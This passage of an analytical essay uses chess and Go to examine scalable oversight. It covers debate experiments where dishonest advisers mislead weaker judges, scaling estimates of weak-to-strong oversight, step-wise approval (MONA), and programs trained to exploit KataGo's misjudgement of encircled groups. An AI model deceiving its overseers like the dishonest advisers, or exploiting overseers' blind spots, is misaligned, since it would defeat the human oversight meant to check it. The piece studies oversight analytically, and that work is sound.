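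The second game had the opposite result. A beginner had one honest and two dishonest advisers, all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Short of time, the beginner took a rook and left their queen open to capture, although the honest adviser had called taking the rook a horrible blunder. The beginner could not follow lines of more than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, which made it harder for the honest one to show that their advice was better.

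The organiser never arranged a third game, and one win and one loss cannot show how often weak players succeed. Suspicion can also hurt a team when everyone is honest. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that merely warning a chess team of AI agents about a possible traitor cut its typical final advantage from about two pawns to half a pawn.

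### What happens as the skill gap grows

Larger experiments have mostly used questions instead of board games. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which a judge heard either two opposing advisers or one, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with one adviser. When that adviser was a person, judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

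A stronger single adviser can make oversight worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. An overseer who can judge good moves but doesn't think of them should benefit from a stronger adviser who is honest. But if the adviser may be defending the wrong answer, greater strength also makes that answer look better.

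Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often weaker AI systems successfully oversee stronger ones in four kinds of contest. They estimated the success rate for a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability. In chess, the stronger player scores about 91% of the points at that gap. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three contests, and the rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger still. A judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks.

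Engels and colleagues also tested a counting game, their closest case to a board game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Once AI systems were capable enough to find the winning strategy, further general ability gave them no advantage. An overseer who knows to aim for 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 can check any opponent's move, however intelligent the opponent is. Chess and Go players are far from having such a strategy, except in endings that tablebases cover.

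Comparable measurements for chess and Go are scarce. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, lists reliance on advice among the topics researchers have studied less in artificial players than in people. Older experience with human-computer teams is more encouraging. According to *Playing Chess With the Devil*, weaker human partners helped partly by choosing between moves when their programs recommended different ones. But those programs were all trying to win, so the person was choosing between honest suggestions.

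### Approving one step at a time

Another approach is to limit what the stronger system learns to do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose the action with the highest

reward now + expected future rewards

It can therefore learn long plans that nobody understands, provided that they pay off. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the second term, so that the program chooses the action with the highest

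reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer approves a step by forecasting how useful it will be, without seeing what follows. The program can still learn to prepare for the distant future, but training rewards it only for steps that look useful to the overseer. In one coding task, a program trained this way earned less training reward than one trained the ordinary way, but its solutions did better on separate, high-quality tests.

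Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to decide on approval. In the strictest, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. An overseer who could not carry out the plan behind h3 would give the move little credit. In a looser version, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right in many cases, the overseer assumes the program will keep acting and asks how useful the step is. An overseer who sees the point of h3 could approve it even if they could not have played the rest of the game as well as the program. Neither version helps an overseer who prefers h4, because the program would learn to play h4.

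The drawback is that the program gives up strategies whose merits the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues write that it will not learn harmful strategies that nobody understands, but will not learn excellent ones either. They say move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach this way. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and proposed it mainly for much more capable systems whose results people might be unable to check.

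How much step-by-step approval weakens a stronger system depends on why people did not play its best moves. If people mostly had not conceived of the moves, approval weakens the system relatively little, because an overseer can recognise a good move once they see it. If people mostly misjudged them, approval removes many of the moves that made the system stronger. The evidence on move 37 points towards misjudgement, which supports the view of Farquhar and colleagues that their method would probably have excluded it. The loss should shrink as overseers learn, though. Professionals who have studied engine games since 2016 would probably approve some moves they would once have vetoed.

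### Judging by results

An overseer can also judge a move by what happens after it, without understanding the reasons for it, so this approach can correct both errors. This could work for move 37 because, as Farquhar and colleagues put it, the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Where the measure of success may be wrong, a strategy that scores well but that nobody understands may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that the measure wrongly rewards. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people may not be able to tell which.

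Even in games, results are useful mainly for finding large errors. If White won 70% of games after h3 and 30% after h4, about 20 games with each move would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates were 52% and 50%, the overseer would need nearly 10,000 games with each move for the same chance. Engines can play that many, but few decisions outside games can be repeated even 20 times under the same conditions.

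Results may also arrive too late to help. Andrulis and colleagues note that in strategic problems a measurable advantage can appear long after the decisive action, and the position may look worse in the meantime. An overseer who checks too early would then stop a good plan because of a temporary loss.

This suggests that chess and Go make oversight look easier than it is elsewhere. Their rules are complete, both sides agree on what counts as winning, and an engine can replay a position any number of times. A method that distinguishes h3 from h4 may fail where people dispute the goal or cannot observe the outcome.

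That is a good reason to discount successes in games, especially those that depend on playing to the end, but a weaker reason to discount failures. The player who chose h4 knew the rules and the goal and could question both advisers, but still trusted the wrong one. They also decided without knowing the result, as overseers usually do outside games. In that experiment, the fixed outcome mainly helped the experimenter, who could tell afterwards which adviser was right.

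Games may also be harder to oversee than some other tasks. In chess, one precise reply can refute a move that is sound on general principles, and the player can't take the move back. In tasks where an overseer can try a plan on a small scale, or reverse it when it goes wrong, the overseer doesn't have to judge it correctly in advance.

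## Preparing for a stronger opponent

Someone playing against a stronger player cannot question it or veto its moves, as an overseer can, and has to commit to a plan before seeing its replies. They can still prepare for replies they will not think of and for positions they will misjudge, but each requires different preparation.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both pointed out that one can predict a stronger player's win without predicting its moves. An amateur playing KataGo can be almost sure of losing and still have no idea where KataGo will put its tenth stone. If the amateur could predict every move, they could play those moves themselves and would be just as strong.

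Confidence about the result has to come from somewhere else, usually from past games or from ratings based on them.

An engine's value estimate is a poor substitute for such a record, because it doesn't allow for the difference in skill. Go handicaps show this. In a two-stone handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two stones on the board. White also gives up most of komi, the points White normally gets for moving second. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, puts the whole advantage at about 18 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Black started one such game in July 2026 with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. That chance would be about right if Black played as well as an engine, but Morse says that professionals who take two stones in casual games against FineArt, another strong engine, lose about 90%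 of the time.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes an opponent whose options people cannot list from one whose winning option they would not recognise even if shown it. This matches the distinction between unconceived and misjudged moves. The professionals who took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake faced the second kind of opponent.

An opponent whose moves players misjudge is harder to prepare for than one whose moves they never consider, because they recognize the danger later. A player who misjudges a winning move may think they are ahead for another 20 moves, while one who overlooked it knows they are in trouble once it has been played.

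### A placeholder for the unknown reply

A player cannot give a probability to a move they are unaware of, but they can suspect that their picture of the game is incomplete. In Halpern and Rêgo's approach, the player adds a placeholder to the game for an enemy move they cannot describe, and estimates the payoff if the opponent plays it. The placeholder then counts as one more possible reply when the player compares plans.

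In the two-player example, A ends the game and takes 1, because the only reply A knows of from B would give A 0. Now suppose A thinks there is a chance q that B has another reply that B would prefer, and guesses that this reply would give A 2. Continuing is then worth 2q to A on average, so A should continue if q is more than one half.

In that game the unknown reply helps A, because both players can gain from it. In Go and chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who judges correctly will play an unforeseen reply only if it is at least as good for the opponent as the replies the player foresaw. Such a reply can never make the player's plan better than it looked.

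Suppose a player has to choose between two plans. The sharp plan starts a fight and gives a 0.70 chance of winning against every reply the player knows, but only 0.20 against a reply they have not foreseen. The solid plan settles the position and gives 0.60 and 0.55. If p is the chance of an unforeseen reply, the plans are worth

sharp: 0.70(1 − p) + 0.20p = 0.70 − 0.50p

solid: 0.60(1 − p) + 0.55p = 0.60 − 0.05p

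The solid plan is better when 0.45p is greater than 0.10, which means when p is above about 22%.

| Chance of an unforeseen reply | Sharp plan | Solid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The player has to guess how much damage a surprise reply would do, though not what the reply would be, and the choice of plan is sensitive to the estimated damage. If the sharp plan still had a 0.40 chance after a surprise, it would remain better until p reached 40%. If a surprise always lost the game, the solid plan would be better once p reached about 15%.

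To help with these guesses, a player could go through their earlier games against the same opponent before a match and count how often it played a reply missing from their notes, separately for sharp and solid plans. They could then check how those games ended. This works only if there are a fair number of games and the opponent keeps surprising the player about as often as before. With a new opponent, the player has little information beyond the general record of people at their level, which is also what lets them predict the result.

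### Distrusting one's own estimates

A placeholder for unconsidered moves doesn't help a player who has listed the winning reply but misjudged it as harmless. A stronger opponent makes this problem worse because it can choose which of the player's errors to exploit.

Suppose a plan allows several continuations, and the player has foreseen them all and values each at 0.60. These estimates are right on average, but each is typically off by 0.10. An opponent with the same judgement has no reason to prefer any one continuation, so the player can expect 0.60. An opponent that knows the true values will pick the continuation the player has overrated most. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the player's true chances after that choice are, on average, as follows.

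| Continuations the opponent can choose from | If estimates are typically off by 0.10 | If they are typically off by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With ten continuations and the larger errors, a position that looks favourable is on average a losing one, even though the player overlooked nothing and is not generally optimistic. Players can correct for this by lowering their evaluation of a plan further when it leaves the opponent more choice, and by preferring positions they can judge accurately. In Go, those are often positions with settled territory, which a player can count.

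An engine's choice of move is also evidence about the position. If it starts a fight, or leaves a group that looks unsafe undefended, the human player can be almost certain that it has a follow-up ready, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A player who thought the group was dying should reconsider before trying to kill it.

Both remedies favour the solid plan in most positions, so a player may not need to know which weakness they have to choose a move. The difference matters more for preparation. Someone who tends to overlook replies should look for more of them and rehearse what to do when an unfamiliar one turns up. Someone who misjudges positions gains little from a longer list of replies and needs practice evaluating the positions they are likely to reach, preferably against an opponent that will exploit their errors.

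### The July 2026 match

Before playing KataGo in Seoul, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, had to prepare both for moves he might not think of and for moves he might misjudge. They played three games, on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, all with a two-stone handicap.

羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) gives the match conditions. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds a move, and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. A player could resign only if they were at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

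Shin studies with engines for more than ten hours a day. By his own account, he had never beaten one in training with a two-stone handicap and had a chance only with three. According to 观察者网, most people in the Go world expected him to lose the match and thought a single win would be a success. They could make that forecast without knowing which moves KataGo would play.

### The third move of game 1

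On the third move, KataGo played what Morse identifies as a three-space high approach, a stone on the fourth line with three empty points between it and an opposing stone in the corner. Shin said afterwards that he had not expected the move at all, that it wiped out everything he had prepared, and that he had even wanted to ask to restart the game.

It is unclear whether Shin had never thought of the move or had thought of it and dismissed it. A professional could easily picture a three-space high approach, and its name uses only standard terms, so he was probably not missing a concept. He may have left it out of his preparation for a reason that had little to do with its quality. KataGo's search has a small random element, which makes the move possible under the match settings but, according to Morse, "astoundingly unlikely". Anyone who prepared by running KataGo at home would have had little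 reason to study it.

So Shin may have judged correctly that the move was improbable, and simply been unlucky. Even then, he needed a placeholder for moves he hadn't studied. A player can't study every unlikely third move, but there are so many that meeting one of them is much more likely than meeting any particular one. Shin could have decided in advance how to play if his preparation became useless.

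The move seems to have hurt Shin mostly through his reaction to it. According to Morse, Shin took it as a sign that KataGo would play moves meant to exploit him rather than the best moves. He became too defensive, and later felt he had to make up for it by being too aggressive.

That suspicion had some basis. KataGo has a handicap mode, which its developers trained by having a version with a large search play against one with a small search. The side with the larger search learned aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. Morse also thought at first that this mode was on, because the move looked odd, but it was off. Two expert players seem to have invented a wrong explanation for a surprise, much like the decision-maker described by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper.

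Shin made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead gradually shrank. He had thought he could hold on through the endgame if he still led by about 13 points in the middle game, which allowed him to lose five or six points before then. He made a small error on move 90, and KataGo exploited it at once. Shin then had to try to capture White's stones in the centre. Hong Min-pyo, the head coach of the Korean national team, said on the broadcast that winning was almost impossible. The attack failed, KataGo captured a large black group in the lower left, and Shin was finally allowed to resign.

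Shin's distrust did not help him here. He reasonably doubted his own estimates where KataGo was steering the game, but he also changed his style of play because of a theory about KataGo's intentions. The discount in the table above was a reason to limit KataGo's choices, but not to play passively if passive moves leave KataGo just as many.

### Shrinking the board

In game 2, Shin chose the flying dagger opening, a long and complicated corner sequence. Morse calls it the most famous and the biggest of the sequences that fill up space. Despite its complexity, the sequence simplified the game for Shin, who had memorised the correct moves, many of them from KataGo itself. Once he had played them, a large part of the board was settled and KataGo had fewer places to catch up.

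Morse suggests that KataGo allowed the sequence because it expected the complications to be too hard for a human, and could not know that its opponent had memorised them. The first part of this explanation probably reads too much into the program, because with its handicap mode off, KataGo searches for the best moves against an opponent like itself and would not have taken into account what a human might find hard. The second part is more plausible, since KataGo's search does not represent what Shin had memorised and so could not deliberately avoid the positions he knew best.

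The opening went as Shin had planned, but KataGo recovered in the middle game and he thought for a while that he was losing. He told reporters that he made himself calm down and then found the right move. He played the endgame without a mistake and won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. Morse says nobody had survived a fight of this kind against such an engine before.

In game 3, KataGo changed its opening and the two sides developed quietly. Shin had said beforehand that he would avoid fights and secure territory. At move 80 he attacked, built up a large area from the top of the board towards the centre, and turned it into territory. He kept recounting the score until the end and won by 11.5 points. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) also credits the win to his strategy of avoiding fights.

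Shin therefore lost 14 of his initial lead of about 18.5 points in game 2 and only 7 in game 3. Morse thinks Shin gave up some of those 7 on purpose, choosing slightly worse moves because they made the rest of the game simpler. This is the same trade as choosing the solid plan at 0.60 over the sharp one at 0.70. But Lantz points out that a player who gives up points deliberately also loses others by accident, and has to leave enough for both.

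### Reading and judging

Morse's view of where Shin was weaker fits the misjudgement explanation. He thinks Shin was better than KataGo at reading out sequences in all three games, but could not tell which of two good-looking results was better when one might leave him ahead by nine points and the other by seven. According to Morse, human players fall behind engines mostly through a long series of errors this small, many worth a fraction of a point and none large enough for anyone to call a mistake.

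Fights are where reading matters most and where, as Wu says, engines are weakest. Shin still had reason to avoid them, even if Morse is right about his reading. A player who is 18 points ahead does not need to win a fight, and one bad result could erase the lead. A fight also leaves several groups unsettled at once, which gives the engine more continuations to choose from and makes each harder to value. Shin could count a quiet position with fixed borders, so his errors there were probably smaller.

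The same approach would probably fail in an even game. A fair komi of around 7.5 points makes the start level, so a player who then slowly loses 7 points will normally lose. Morse observes that Shin's score in game 3 seems to imply he could have kept an even game close, but says he doesn't believe it. A player without a lead may have to accept the sharp plan, because a plan that usually loses badly but sometimes wins is better than one that reliably loses by a few points.

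### How much the result shows

If Shin's chance in each game had been 10%, like that of professionals against FineArt, he would have had about a 3% chance of winning at least two games out of three. His chance was probably higher, because professionals play FineArt with only one minute a move and little at stake, while Shin had five hours and had prepared for this engine.

The settings also helped Shin. KataGo had little time, could not search during Shin's turns, and did not play the aggressive moves its handicap mode would have suggested. Morse thinks those moves might have been enough to win game 2. Amateurs who ran much longer KataGo searches at home also found different moves for it in that game.

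Shin said that he had not beaten AI but was sure he had narrowed the gap (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*). The sponsors hope to hold a match every year, according to Morse, and next time they may turn on the handicap mode and let KataGo think during its opponent's turns. That would better test the simplifying strategy, since the engine would search for moves that are hard for a weaker player to answer.

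### When the stronger player misjudges

The forecast that the stronger player will win can also fail, as it did with KataGo. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues reported that they had trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, and that the programs won because KataGo misjudged encircled groups. A human far below KataGo's general level could also beat it by copying the programs' method, without any handicap mode or special hardware.

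In these positions, a ring of stones encloses an enemy group and is itself surrounded by other stones. Whether the ring survives depends on which group runs out of liberties first. KataGo could treat the ring as safe when its opponent was about to capture it.

KataGo had the capturing moves among its options but misjudged the positions they led to. The programs steered the game towards the positions that KataGo overrated most, as a strong engine does to a human in the table of continuations. Lee Sedol's move 78 had also led AlphaGo into a position it misjudged, but other players could learn to set up the encircled group that KataGo misjudged.

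Self-play is poor protection against an error like this. If both sides overrate the ring, neither has a reason to build the position that would expose the error, so the network gets few examples to learn from. In terms of the earlier calculation, KataGo had been practising against an opponent with exactly the same judgement, the only kind that does not single out its errors.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on the positions it had misjudged. Morse, an experienced player, says the most obvious attacks are now "sort of patched" and that anyone who tries the ring today will fail. This is an impression rather than a measured success rate, and it concerns the known versions of the attack. This training corrects the network's values for positions similar to the examples, but it does not show the developers where the next error is.

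Morse believes that many other such patterns exist. The encircled group became famous partly because people could understand and repeat it, and he sees no reason why the remaining errors should be so simple. He thinks each would be short-lived, because the developers could train KataGo on it as soon as someone found it. That is reassuring for a game, where losing a match does little harm and the developers can try again, but it would not have helped someone who had to rely on KataGo's judgement in the game where the error first appeared.

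Shin did not use the ring attack, and Morse thinks it would have been a dull way to win. But he does look for errors in KataGo's judgement. In commentaries on his own championship games, Shin has sometimes called a move that KataGo recommends a mistake and given the move he believes is correct.

KataGo can make these errors and still be extremely strong. Morse estimates that a perfect player who didn't know what KataGo gets wrong would beat it by less than 14 points, and perhaps by no more than komi. Without that knowledge, even perfect play might rarely lead to an encircled group. An opponent who knows the flaw can aim for it from the first move, and may win by far more than 14 points while playing much worse everywhere else.

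Human players can have the same problem with their training partners. Before 2017, a professional who wanted to test the early 3-3 invasion would have practised with other professionals. Few of them would have played it often enough, or followed it up well enough, to show that the standard verdict was wrong.
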